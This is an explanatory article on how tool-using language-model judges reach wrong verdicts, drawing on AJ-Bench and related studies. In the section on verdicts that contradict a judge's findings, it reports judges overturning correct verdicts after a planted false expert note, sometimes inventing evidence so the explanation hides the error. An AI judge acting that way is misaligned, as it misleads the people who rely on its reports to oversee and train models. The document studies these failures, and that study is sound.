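# How Language-Model Judges Go Wrong When They Use Tools

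## How a judge with tools reaches a verdict

A language-model judge is a language model that grades, compares or verifies work, usually the output of another model. It may return a score, a choice between two answers, a pass or fail, or a written critique. In the simplest case, it works from text alone. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this case as ŷ = J(x, C), where the judge J takes a piece of work x and some context C, such as the question and a marking scheme, and returns a verdict ŷ. Besides x and C, this judge has only what it learned in training.

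Developers use language-model judges because the alternatives are slow or crude. Human graders cost money and disagree with one another. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE cost little to run, but they count the words that an output shares with a reference text, so they don't work without one. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts spent 86.5 hours grading software written by three AI systems. A judge with tools did the same grading in about two hours, for about $31 in fees. Developers now use judges to rank models, filter training data, and supply the scores in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever earns a high score. If a judge keeps making the same mistake during this training, the model can learn that mistake.

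Text alone often leaves out information the judge needs. An agent (a model that acts in steps, for instance by running commands or editing files) may report that it has copied a database, and the report can look fine even if the new database is empty. Other claims depend on facts that the judge never learned or that have changed since its training, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. Models of a few years ago were also poor at arithmetic. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) pointed out that human graders use a search engine or a calculator in such cases, and proposed letting the model do the same.

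Their system, Themis, was a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) with seven tools. It wrote down a thought, called a tool, stored the result, wrote a rationale and then gave a score. On the team's own test set it ranked 93.3% of answer pairs correctly, against 75.6% for the same base model without tools, but on questions that called for Google search it did worse than the base model, at 64.9% against 72.4%. Search-based fact-checkers followed in 2024. One of them, SAFE, splits a long answer into single facts and sends Google a query for each, according to *SAGE* (2025), which presents a later evaluator of the same family. In October 2024 Zhuge and colleagues introduced the name "Agent-as-a-Judge" for a judge that could map a software project, find the files relevant to a requirement and read them. Two surveys later appeared under the same title. The first, by You, Cai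 and colleagues (January 2026), sorted the systems by how freely they act: some follow a fixed procedure, some change course depending on what they find, and a few revise their own criteria. The November survey used a stricter definition, under which at least one step must gather evidence, verify something specific or reconsider a judgement in the light of another check, and the result must feed into the verdict. A panel of models that criticise each other's reasoning meets that definition without using tools, so "agent-as-a-judge" covers more than tool-using judges.

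Tools have not always improved verdicts. In November, You and colleagues compared five of these more elaborate judges with three reasoning models without tools, on three standard sets of answer pairs, and found no consistent advantage. Themis scored between 50% and 52%, about the same as guessing. The comparison is loose because the judges use different base models and many of the pairs need no outside evidence. Still, a tool can help only if the judge uses it well, which takes several separate decisions.

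### The judging loop and where errors enter it

The November survey describes the process in four lines:

```
a_t ~ π( · | s_t )             choose an action
o_t = Ω( a_t )                 receive the output
s_(t+1) = u( s_t, a_t, o_t )   update the state
ŷ = g( s_T )                   give the verdict
```

The state s at step t consists of the work being judged, the instructions, and the record of the judge's earlier calls and their outputs. A policy π picks the next action a from that state (the wavy sign means the choice can involve chance). The tool Ω, such as a browser or a program interpreter, returns an output o. The update u adds the output to the state, and after T steps g turns the final state into a verdict. The policy may be a list of checks fixed in advance, or it may react to each output, and T may be fixed or left to the judge. In practice, one language model usually fills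 all three roles, π, u and g, as it reads a growing transcript.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of test cases for tool-using judges. It opens with the example of a judge looking up a release date, and it prints one such check in full. A search agent was asked to find three films of 2024 that opened in cinemas on the same day in the United States and mainland China. It named *The Beekeeper*, gave 12 January 2024 as the shared date, and included links. The judge starts with the question, the scoring rule and the agent's report in its state. It opens three of the linked pages in turn, adds what it finds on each to its state, and passes the claim.

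The judge could have skipped the check. The report looked careful, with a source beside every date, and a judge that relied on appearance would have passed it without opening the browser. The opposite error, a needless call, does occur in the printed run. Before opening any page, the judge took a snapshot of the browser, which could not tell it anything about the film. A judge that decides to call a tool must also ask for the right thing. A search for the title and "release date" might well return only the American date and leave the Chinese half of the claim untested. Errors in whether to call and in what to ask both belong to π.

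The tool may then return something false, out of date or incomplete, which is an error in Ω. For example, a fan page can list an announced date that the distributor later moved. Information can also be lost in AJ-Bench's own set-up. Because web pages are long, the judging model first summarises each page and then judges from the summary, without any dates that the summary left out.

Reading the output is part of the update u. A film's page may list a festival premiere, a cinema opening and a digital release, when the question asked only about the ordinary cinema opening. In the printed run, the agent had cited a Box Office Mojo page for the American date. The judge opened it as the American page but then noted that it confirmed the *Chinese* date. Either the agent had mislabelled its source or the judge misread the page. According to the judge, a later page listed both dates, so the mistake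 did no harm, but it would have if the judge had stopped earlier. The update can also carry old mistakes forward. Zhuge and colleagues at first gave their judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but removed it because one wrong verdict could lead to a chain of others.

A judge can also get both dates right and still fail the claim because it gives the evidence too little weight. To produce this error deliberately, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave tool-using judges a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge gave on its own. In one case, the judge queried the new database after a transfer, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and still failed the transfer, deferring to the expert. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, judges who saw the note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts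 they had got right without it. The note is blunter than most hints a judge would meet in practice, but judges still reversed about one in ten correct verdicts when given a much weaker note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work. In the loop, this error falls between u and g, because the evidence is in the state but the verdict does not follow from it.

Finally, software has to turn the judge's closing words into a label. The four lines have no letter for this step. Shi and colleagues describe a judge that looked for a required file and reported that it did not exist, but the system still stored the verdict as a pass.

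The way to fix an error depends on where it enters. If a judge never called the tool, sent it the wrong query or got a bad page, it lacks evidence that another search may supply. If it misread or discounted a good page, more effort may not help, because it already has the evidence. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the two Claude judges, made by Anthropic, gave up correct verdicts somewhat more often in runs where they took more steps. These correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23) and run the other way for the two open-weight judges, and difficult cases may take more steps anyway.

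### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Whatever its cause, a wrong pass-or-fail verdict is either a false acceptance, in which the judge passes incorrect work, or a false rejection, in which it fails correct work. The usual measures of a judge's performance are all calculated from the counts of these two errors and of correct verdicts.

In the trial by Zhuge and colleagues, MetaGPT, an open-source system that writes software, attempted 55 programming tasks, each with a list of requirements. Three experts debated until they agreed on which requirements its work satisfied. An unaided judge and a tool-using judge then graded the work against the same requirements.

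| | Unaided judge | Tool-using judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 47 | 66 |
| False acceptances | 24 | 27 |
| False rejections | 34 | 15 |
| Correct rejections | 261 | 258 |
| Agreement | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| Precision | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Recall | 58.0% | 81.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% | 75.9% |

Zhuge and colleagues published percentages rather than counts, so the counts above are the whole numbers that reproduce those percentages, assuming the pass rates and agreement rates cover the same judgements. Each count may be off by one or two, because they add up to 366, one more than the 365 requirements the paper mentions, and no whole numbers fit the percentages for another of the three systems.

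Agreement is the share of all verdicts that match the experts', which for the unaided judge is (47 + 261) / 366. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that deserved to pass, 47 / (47 + 24), and it falls as false acceptances rise. Recall is the share of satisfactory work that the judge passed, 47 / (47 + 34), and it falls as false rejections rise. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), an average that stays low if either is low. Some studies give error rates instead. The false rejection rate is the share of satisfactory work that the judge failed, 34 / 81, or 42%, which equals 1 minus recall. The false acceptance rate is the share of unsatisfactory work that the judge passed, 24 / 285, or 8.4%.

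Agreement rates of 84% without tools and 89% with them understate the difference between the two judges. MetaGPT satisfied only 81 of the requirements, so a judge that rejected every requirement would have agreed with the experts 78% of the time. Zhuge and colleagues warn that agreement misleads when most of the work fails. Recall shows the difference more clearly, because tools cut false rejections from 34 to 15. Tools did not reduce false acceptances, which went from 24 to 27, a change too small to mean much.

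F1 has a limitation too, because it leaves out correct rejections. If half the work is right, a judge that passes everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 67%, so an F1 of 70% on such a set is poor. The meaning of these scores also depends on which outcome a study counts as positive. Here it is work that deserves to pass, but in a study that counts a caught error as the positive case, low recall means false acceptances.

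All of these measures treat the experts' verdict as correct. Before the three experts debated, any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. Their consensus surely kept some mistakes, so a few of the judges' "errors" may actually be mistakes by the experts.

### Calling tools and grading tool calls

A judge that calls tools is easy to confuse with one that grades another agent's tool calls. The second kind reads a record of the agent's searches and commands and assesses whether they were sound, and it may have no tools of its own. The term *agent-as-a-judge* now covers both. For example, *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), an early review, describes a judge that follows another agent's steps and uses tools "if needed".

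*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests how well judges grade such records. Each test inserts one fault into a copy of a research agent's work and checks whether judges notice it. The best overall scores were 45.7% for faults in the agent's reasoning, 54.5% for faults in its tool use and 47.5% for faults in its final report. Several of the strongest models spotted faults in the structure of a call fairly easily, but had much more difficulty spotting statements that the agent's evidence did not support. These results are relevant to every tool-using judge, since it also has to read and weigh outputs. They cannot show whether a judge would have made the right calls itself, because the agent had already chosen them.

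The judges that Brown and colleagues tested had tools and also read the full record of the agent's work. To find out why a judge had abandoned a correct verdict, the researchers gave the record of the judge's own run to a panel of three language models, which chose among three causes by majority vote. The panel attributed 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' lapses to deference, meaning that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then overruled itself. One panel member, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges being tested, and it broke ties. The breakdown by cause deserves less confidence than the count of overturned verdicts, because it rests mainly on language models grading tool calls, while the count rests on automatic checks that came with the tasks.

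## Checking files, databases and web pages: the errors found in AJ-Bench

AJ-Bench, the source of the film example above, contains 155 tasks and 516 attempts by AI agents to complete them. Shi and colleagues published it in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Each attempt, or each item within it, is labelled a success or failure. In 183 of the attempts, an agent searched the web and wrote up what it found. In 229, it reorganised files or worked on a database, and in 104, it edited a slide deck, text document or spreadsheet by clicking and typing.

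In every AJ-Bench task except web search, the judge can inspect the agent's finished work. For these tasks, AJ-Bench keeps the starting state and a list of the agent's actions. Before the judge begins, software repeats those actions in order, so that the files, database or open document end up as the agent left them. The judge receives tools suited to the task, including 14 tools for file tasks and 9 for database tasks. For web search there is nothing to rebuild, and the judge opens live pages in a browser.

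The final state can differ from what the agent's steps suggest. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), which describes a system for operating desktop software, gives the example of an agent that types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before saving. Every screenshot looks right, but the file on disk has not changed. The system's judge can read files and query databases on the live machine but cannot alter them. AJ-Bench's document judge can click, type and drag in the live document, so a careless check could change the document.

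Shi and colleagues labelled the file and database tasks using the checking scripts in *MCPMark* (2025), a set of agent tasks that each have a fixed starting state and a program to test the result. They then corrected the labels by hand. They also inspected every document attempt, because scripts that compare a document with a reference copy miss some details. Human annotators labelled most of the search items, but six language models voted on the labels for 27 search reports. An "error" in those reports means only that the judge disagreed with most of the six.

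Tools raised F1 by about 13 points for both models that Shi and colleagues tested in full, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek had the best overall score with tools, 77%, which was two points higher than the score of Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools.

### False acceptances that tools left in place

F1 does not show which kind of error the tools removed, so the table below gives both error rates for DeepSeek, as percentages averaged over three runs. "Wide" search tasks call for a broad table of facts, and "deep" ones need several linked steps of research.

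| Task | False rejection, unaided | False rejection, with tools | False acceptance, unaided | False acceptance, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 30 | 17 | 44 | 41 |
| Deep search | 49 | 17 | 21 | 36 |
| Files | 30 | 9 | 50 | 49 |
| Databases | 11 | 6 | 70 | 57 |
| Slides | 54 | 21 | 11 | 11 |
| Text documents | 25 | 17 | 39 | 28 |
| Spreadsheets | 28 | 21 | 33 | 19 |

False rejections fell in every row. On file tasks they fell from 30% to 9%, while false acceptances barely moved. The exact percentages fit a set of 58 successful attempts and 71 failed ones, each judged three times. On that reading, DeepSeek passed 106 of 213 failed attempts without tools and 105 with them. On database tasks, tools did prevent some false acceptances, but the judge still passed more than half of the failed work. (The recall figures printed for DeepSeek on databases conflict with these rates.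 The rates fit the reported F1 and the recall figures don't.)

A likely reason is that passing work takes more checking than failing it. A judge that wrongly suspects a file is missing can correct itself by looking in the folder. To pass the work correctly, it has to check every requirement, including those the agent forgot. In one run that Shi and colleagues print, an agent had to collect every 2024 date from a folder of files into a single list. The judge opened some of the files named in the list and confirmed that they contained 2024 dates, which supports those entries but can't show that the list is complete. Later it opened four more files to look for dates the agent had missed. It checked the sorting from the first three entries and the last one, then passed the work with high confidence.

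The two judges were also given different instructions, which may explain some of the difference in their results. On file and database tasks, Shi and colleagues told the judge without tools to pass work only if the format matched exactly, nothing required was missing and nothing extra had been added. They told the judge with tools to be thorough and check all the requirements, without spelling out those conditions.

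Deep search is the one row where DeepSeek's false acceptances rose with tools, from 21% to 36%. Both judges were told to fail any claim they could not verify, which covers many claims when there is no browser. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an agent dated the latest version of a technical report to 9 August 2025. The unaided judge replied that it could not confirm the date, while the tool-using judge opened the report's page and found 19 September. An unaided judge that fails whatever it cannot confirm will accept little bad work, but it will also fail a lot of good work. DeepSeek failed about half of the good work. With a browser, a judge may sometimes accept a false claim because it finds a page that only seems to support it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and GPT-5 mini's false acceptances on deep search fell slightly with tools, from 39% to 37%.

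DeepSeek's F1 on deep search still rose by 19 points, because false rejections fell so much. But someone screening a report for false claims might prefer the unaided judge, which let through about a fifth of the bad items.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from just under 70% without tools to 63% with them, close to the 62% a judge would get by passing all 129 attempts. Three other models in the comparison, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, gained between two and four points with tools. Shi and colleagues give no error rates for Claude, so the drop could come from passing more bad work, failing more good work, or both.

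All of these judges had to choose between pass and fail. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that may abstain when its findings are inconclusive or when repeated checks disagree. On tasks from OSWorld, the collection from which AJ-Bench takes its document tasks, its false acceptance rate was 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for a judge built on a vision-language model and 25.9% for automatically written checking programs. VeriCUA gave a verdict in 78% of cases and was right in 88.7% of those. Abstentions count as fails, which can't add false acceptances but can lower recall, and VeriCUA's recall was lower than that of either alternative. These cases differ from AJ-Bench's, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, VeriCUA's lower false acceptance rate suggests that some false acceptances come from requiring a verdict when the evidence is weak.

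### How the failures divide

Shi and colleagues also sorted DeepSeek's failures as a judge into four types: skipping a necessary check, calling the wrong tool, misreading the output, and reasoning badly from evidence it had read correctly. They did so with the model's "thinking" mode (extended reasoning before each reply) both off and on. Each cell gives the percentage of failures with thinking off, then on. A zero stands for a share they call negligible.

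| Task | Skipped check | Wrong tool | Misread output | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 12 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 57 / 55 | 31 / 34 |
| Deep search | 4 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 40 / 30 | 54 / 68 |
| Files | 5 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 56 / 79 | 37 / 21 |
| Databases | 6 / 27 | 3 / 0 | 48 / 33 | 42 / 40 |
| Slides | 22 / 14 | 0 / 0 | 67 / 43 | 11 / 43 |
| Text documents | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 67 / 83 | 33 / 17 |
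| Spreadsheets | 20 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 80 | 20 / 20 |

Misreading and wrong reasoning together make up at least 73% of failures in every row, with thinking on or off. In web search, misreading accounts for 30% to 57% of failures and wrong reasoning for 31% to 68%. The corresponding ranges are 33% to 79% and 21% to 42% on files and databases, and 43% to 83% and 11% to 43% on documents. Wrong-tool errors never exceed 3%, partly because each judge received only tools that suited its task. A judge with a calculator, a browser and a program interpreter has more chances to choose the wrong tool.

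The table covers a single model from late 2025, and some of its percentages describe very few cases. On slides with thinking off, the shares of 22.2%, 66.7% and 11.1% are consistent with nine failures: two skipped checks, six misreadings and one case of wrong reasoning. With thinking on, the shares are consistent with seven failures. Sorting just two or three cases differently would be enough to produce the apparent jump in wrong reasoning from 11% to 43%.

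The file and database rows are more reliable. With thinking off, the file percentages are consistent with 41 failures and the database percentages with 33, close to the roughly 40 and 33 per run that the error rates imply. The error rates also imply that about 35 of the 40 file failures and 30 of the 33 database failures were false acceptances, so for these tasks the table mostly describes how the judge came to accept bad work.

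With thinking on, the file percentages (79.2% and 20.8%) could mean 24 failures, 48 or a higher multiple of 24. The total can be worked out from the F1 score, which equals 2TP / (2TP + E), where TP is the number of correct passes and E is the number of false acceptances plus false rejections. Only 48 errors fit an F1 of 68.8% with 58 successful attempts, giving 43 false acceptances and 5 false rejections. On files, there were therefore fewer cases of wrong reasoning with thinking on than with it off (10 instead of 15), but more misreadings (38 instead of 23). The same arithmetic gives 30 database failures with thinking on, 8 of which were skipped checks, compared with 2 skipped checks with thinking off. These figures seem to come from one run in each mode, and a second run might give different results.

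The sorting of failures into four types may also be unreliable. Shi and colleagues define each type in a phrase but don't explain how they assigned failures to the types, and two of the three failures they describe at length don't fit their labels well.

### The unrenamed paper, the VoteNet bug and the duplicate files

In one task, an agent had to find a particular mathematics paper among many and rename it `answer.html`. It read 51 papers and renamed none of them. As mentioned earlier, the judge reported the file missing, but the system stored a pass. Shi and colleagues classify this as a failure to call tools, adding "system issue", but the judge made the one call it needed and interpreted the result correctly. They attribute the error either to the judge running out of its allowance of text before it could give a final verdict, or to the software picking up an earlier, incorrect verdict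 from the transcript. A longer search would not have helped in either case. The system needs to treat a missing verdict as missing and read only the final verdict.

In another task, an agent had to fix a bug in VoteNet, a program that detects objects in three-dimensional scans. One layer of its neural network receives two sets of 256 values joined together, so its input size should be 512, but the code set it to 256. The agent did not change that line and added an unrelated one elsewhere. The judge read the whole file, hundreds of lines long, and followed the data through several other layers. Much of its analysis focused on the part related to the agent's edit, and it never checked the input size of the faulty layer.

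Shi and colleagues call this misinterpreted tool output, and explain that the judge lacked the knowledge to find the bug and that the agent's edit distracted it. But nothing in their account shows the judge misreading a line. The line was in the output and the judge did not check it, so the error is closer to a skipped check, even though no further call was strictly necessary. The distinction affects how to prevent the error, because a judge that misunderstands code needs to get better at reading it, while one that follows the agent's edit might do better if it looked for the bug on its own before reading the agent's fix. If the judge could run code, passing sample data through the layer would also have exposed the mismatch.

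In the third case, an agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a folder called `duplicates`. It moved only one copy from each pair. The judge read and hashed the files (a hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so identical files have identical hashes) and correctly identified seven pairs. It then considered whether the task required moving both copies or just one. It remarked that a file with duplicate content isn't unique, which supports moving both, but it called the agent's interpretation "defensible and consistent" and passed the work. The checking script fails any attempt that leaves a duplicated file in the original folder.

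The label "wrong reasoning from correct evidence" fits this case better than the other two labels, since the judge had every fact it needed but misinterpreted the task. The words "all files with duplicate content" favour the strict reading, but someone tidying a real folder would often want to keep one copy in place, and the judge could not see the script. Shi and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous descriptions by hand, but they may have missed this one.

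Checking scripts can be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited recorded failures and found that the answer matching in WebArena, a set of website tasks, had rejected acceptable work in 21.7% of cases. In one case, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but WebArena scored it as a failure. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to get a laptop's battery percentage on a machine that had no battery data. Shi and colleagues checked their labels by hand, so AJ-Bench probably has a lower rate of such mistakes. If some remain, wrong labels account for part of DeepSeek's false acceptance rate on files.

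The three examples suggest that the "misread output" column covers cases where the judge never looked at a detail, as well as cases where it looked and misunderstood. Three examples are too few to show how much the failure table would change if the errors were sorted more strictly.

### Verdicts that contradict the judge's own findings

The renaming case is an extreme example of a judge that finds the right answer and returns the wrong one. The software was probably at fault. In other cases, the model itself writes down a finding and then gives a verdict that doesn't follow from it.

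Judges also do this without tools. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares language-model judges with expert markers on students' mathematics. In two of its worked cases, the judge names the student's key error and still awards too many marks. The experts insisted on every step in the marking scheme, while the judge was lenient when the solution looked plausible or reached the right result. The judge may have been similarly lenient about the duplicate files, where it stated the rule and then excused the agent from following it.

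Brown and colleagues, whose false expert note appeared in the previous section, ran three of their five sets of tests on AJ-Bench's file, database and deep-search tasks. In all three, a note claiming that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a note claiming that it had succeeded. DeepSeek's tendency to pass bad work is the opposite error, but the results don't conflict, because Brown and colleagues counted only attempts that a judge had got right at first, which excluded bad work that it had already passed. The results suggest that a judge that passes bad work when left alone can also be persuaded to fail good work.

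Deference to the expert was one cause of the overturned verdicts. Judges also sometimes invented evidence for the new verdict, or stopped looking as soon as something seemed to agree with the note. The two open-weight judges showed a mixture of all three causes. A verdict based on invented evidence matches its explanation, so someone who read only the explanation would not notice the problem.

That limits a natural remedy, having a second model compare each verdict with its explanation. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) does this for judges of code by giving GPT-4o the verdict and the written reasons, telling it not to assess the code, and asking whether the two are consistent, contradictory or unclear. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets a stricter rule. A pass is consistent only if the explanation supports every required part of the criterion, while a fail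 is consistent if the explanation shows that at least one part is missing, contradicted or insufficient. An explanation too vague to justify the verdict also counts as inconsistent.

An auditor of this kind should catch the renaming error, since the judge wrote that the file didn't exist but the recorded verdict was a pass. It might also catch the judge that relied on an expert's word to fail a sound database transfer, because that judge had found no fault itself. It would probably miss the duplicate files, where the judge's explanation supported its verdict, and the VoteNet bug, unless it knew to ask about the faulty layer. Comparing a verdict with its explanation can catch a verdict that doesn't follow from it, but not an incomplete inspection that the judge described accurately.

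### More turns, more reasoning and more to look at

If many errors come from incomplete inspection, giving the judge more turns should help. Shi and colleagues tested this on file and document tasks by varying DeepSeek's turn limit from 1 to 32. F1 rose with the limit in all four groups of tasks, and most of the gain came from the first few extra turns. Slides and text documents benefited most, perhaps because the judge has to move through a document to see all of it. The only results are F1 scores, which don't show whether the extra turns reduced false acceptances or mainly stopped the judge from rejecting good work.

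The effect of more reasoning was less consistent. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4% overall at low effort, 76.0% at medium and 73.8% at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3% with thinking off and 77.1% with it on. That 0.2-point difference is well within the variation between runs, although Shi and colleagues describe the thinking version as worse. With thinking on, DeepSeek did worse on files, consistent with the failure counts, but better on spreadsheets, where F1 rose from 80% to 86%. There were only 38 spreadsheet attempts, so the rise depends on a few verdicts.

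The judges' scores also depended on the software around the model. Shi and colleagues rebuilt their judges in ReAct, a common design in which the model must write out its reasoning and next action at every step. They report that both designs consistently beat unaided judging, but on wide search GPT-5 mini scored 61% unaided, 66% with tools in the original design and only 51% with tools in ReAct. On slides, DeepSeek did better in ReAct, scoring 95% compared with 83% in the original design.

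For documents, Shi and colleagues also varied what the judge could see. It received a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. An accessibility tree is a text listing of the items in a window with their names and positions, originally meant for screen readers. The results, as F1 percentages, were:

| Task and judge | Tree only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides, GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 69.8 | 77.3 |
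| Slides, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| Text documents, GPT-5 mini | 72.2 | 76.9 | 54.5 |
| Text documents, Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 91.7 | 66.7 |
| Spreadsheets, GPT-5 mini | 81.9 | 82.9 | 92.3 |
| Spreadsheets, Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 85.7 | 90.0 |

On spreadsheets, both judges did best with the two sources together. On text documents, the combination was the worst choice for both, more than 20 points below the screenshot alone. Shi and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracts the judge. The two sources may also have disagreed. The judge's instructions warn that the tree may normalise formatting, and formatting is often what a text-document task asks the agent to change. A judge that sees double spacing in the screenshot and different spacing in the tree has to decide which to believe. With only 24 text-document attempts, GPT-5 mini's drop could come from as few as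 four verdicts, but Gemini 3 Flash showed a drop of similar size.

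## Deciding whether to call a tool, and which one

A judge with several tools has to decide whether any of them suits the task. AJ-Bench gave each judge only suitable tools, but skipped checks still made up as much as 27% of DeepSeek's failures on one group of tasks. A judge that grades everything from poems to programs has to rule out unsuitable tools itself. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge designed for such varied work. It picks the better of two responses to the same prompt and can use a web fact-checker, a code interpreter and an arithmetic checker.

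### Routing responses to three tools

The judge works in four steps.

1. A language model reads each response separately and fills in a form. For the fact-checker, it records whether the response contains facts that a web search could check, whether it resembles an encyclopedia page, whether it is really a maths solution or a word count, and how confident the model is, from 0 to 5, that a search would help. The code tool has a single entry, whether the text "might benefit from running code". The arithmetic tool also has one, whether the text involves maths that may benefit from careful checking.
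2. Fixed rules turn the form into a choice of tools, and more than one can run. If no tool suits either response, the system falls back on an ordinary unaided judge. If tools suit only one of the two responses, the system chooses between the tools and the unaided judge at random, with equal odds.
3. Each chosen tool runs once on each response. The fact-checker is a version of SAFE and searches up to three times for each fact in the response. The code tool has a model write and run tests in OpenAI's code interpreter, and only the model's final conclusion goes to the next step. The arithmetic tool uses the same interpreter with instructions for checking maths.
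4. A language model reads both responses and all the tool outputs, and picks the better response.

The judge therefore chooses its tools before it sees any output. If the fact-checker is useless for a response, this judge can't switch to another tool. The verdict in step 4 also replaces the unaided judge's verdict instead of being combined with it, so even a correct unaided verdict can't offset a misleading tool output.

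Findeis and colleagues fixed this much in advance because their early prototypes, which gave the model more freedom, were unreliable. When they simply gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search, its accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of four test sets. With one of their two prompts, GPT-4o often stopped following the required answer format, so the software could not read those verdicts.

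### Gains on hard code and losses on easy code

The router rarely missed a response that its tools were meant for. On three test sets built around the tools, it fell back on the unaided judge for 0.2% of pairs (competition programming), 0.3% (school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed) and 2.2% (long factual answers). It more often ran tools on responses they weren't meant for. Findeis and colleagues also tested it on 1,554 pairs of general chat and safety responses, where the tools were of little use. It fell back on the unaided judge for 73.9% of these pairs and ran tools on the rest, about 400.

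Those calls lowered overall accuracy by at most 2 points. When the system falls back, it keeps the unaided judge's verdict, so the whole loss comes from the quarter of pairs on which tools ran. A 2-point loss overall therefore means a loss of nearly 8 points on those pairs.

Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the chat and safety pairs on which the judge had used tools and given a wrong verdict. In 9 of them, the judge had chosen an unsuitable tool. Typically, the prompt was one that a model should refuse, but the judge ran the fact-checker and preferred the more accurate answer to the refusal. In 18 of the 30, including 6 of those 9, the judge was also wrong without tools. That seems to leave only three cases in which the choice of tool could have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and nine with neither problem. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often the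 judge chose an unsuitable tool and still reached the right verdict.

The largest gain came on competition programming. Each of the 310 pairs contained a correct solution and a failing one that GPT-4 had written. The unaided judge with the most detailed instructions picked the correct solution only 38% of the time, and with the routed tools it reached 72%. The other unaided judges also scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges favoured code in the style of their own model family. Reversing the 38% judge's verdicts would have given 62%, so much of the improvement may come from escaping that bias.

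On short, easy programming exercises, unaided judges using GPT-4-class models were right more than 97% of the time, and the routed tools lowered their accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code added noise. The form in step 1 makes this drop likely, since it has an entry for whether running code might help but none for whether the judge can already tell which answer is right.

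On long factual answers, tools helped more when the unaided judge was weaker. A GPT-4o judge with a one-line instruction rose from 63% to 81% with tools, while one with detailed instructions rose from 78% to 80%. On the hard school maths problems, the judge with detailed instructions and no tools beat every version with tools.

These experiments used GPT-4o and older models, but the same pattern has appeared since. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares how accurately Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged pairs of responses with and without a code interpreter. On instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, the interpreter raised accuracy from 75.0% to 84.0%. On RewardBench, a general collection that includes the chat and safety pairs above, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 90.1%.

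### When a call is worth making

These results follow from a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the judge's verdict is right without a call and q the chance that it is right with one. Let L be the cost of a wrong verdict and c the cost of the call in money and time. Without the call, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. With it, the expected cost is (1 − q)L + c. The call is worth making when the second is smaller, which simplifies to:

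```
(q − p) × L > c
```

A tool call is worth making when the expected gain in accuracy, q − p, multiplied by the cost of a wrong verdict, exceeds the cost of the call. On competition programming, q − p was 0.34, so a 10-cent call is worth making if a wrong verdict costs more than about 29 cents. If a tool would raise accuracy only from 97% to 98%, the same call is worth making only if a wrong verdict costs more than $10. If the tool lowers accuracy, so that q is less than p, even a free call does harm, and the harm grows with the cost of a wrong verdict.

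Suppose an unaided judge is right 97% of the time, a tool is right 90% of the time, and the judge always defers to the tool. In 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts, the judge alone makes 30 errors. If the two make mistakes independently, the tool corrects 27 of those errors but overturns 97 of the 970 correct verdicts, so errors rise from 30 to 100. Correlated mistakes would change how many verdicts are overturned but not the total of 100, because a judge that always defers is exactly as accurate as the tool. When the two disagree in this example, the judge is right in 97 of 124 cases, or 78%, so it would do better to ignore the tool.

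The same tool can still help if the judge can identify the cases where its own accuracy is low. Suppose the judge is 99% accurate on 900 of the 1,000 cases (9 errors) and 79% accurate on the other 100 (21 errors). Calling the tool only for those 100 cuts their errors from 21 to 10, and the total from 30 to 19. Whether the tool helps depends on the judge's accuracy on the case at hand, which its average accuracy can hide.

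False acceptances may also be more or less harmful than false rejections. On AJ-Bench's deep-search tasks, tools cut DeepSeek's false rejections by 32 points and raised its false acceptances by 15. If half the items are good and we ignore the expense of the calls, the tools are worth using only if a false acceptance does less than about 2.1 times as much harm as a false rejection.

Nobody knows q − p for a single case in advance. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured it by running each case twice, once without the tool and once with the model forced to use it. In a third run, the model decided for itself. Their models were answering questions rather than judging, but they faced the same choice of whether to call a tool. One task was to describe 500 people, places and things that had come up in real chats, with web search available. The table gives scores out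 of 1, and the last column takes the better of the first two runs for each case.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 |
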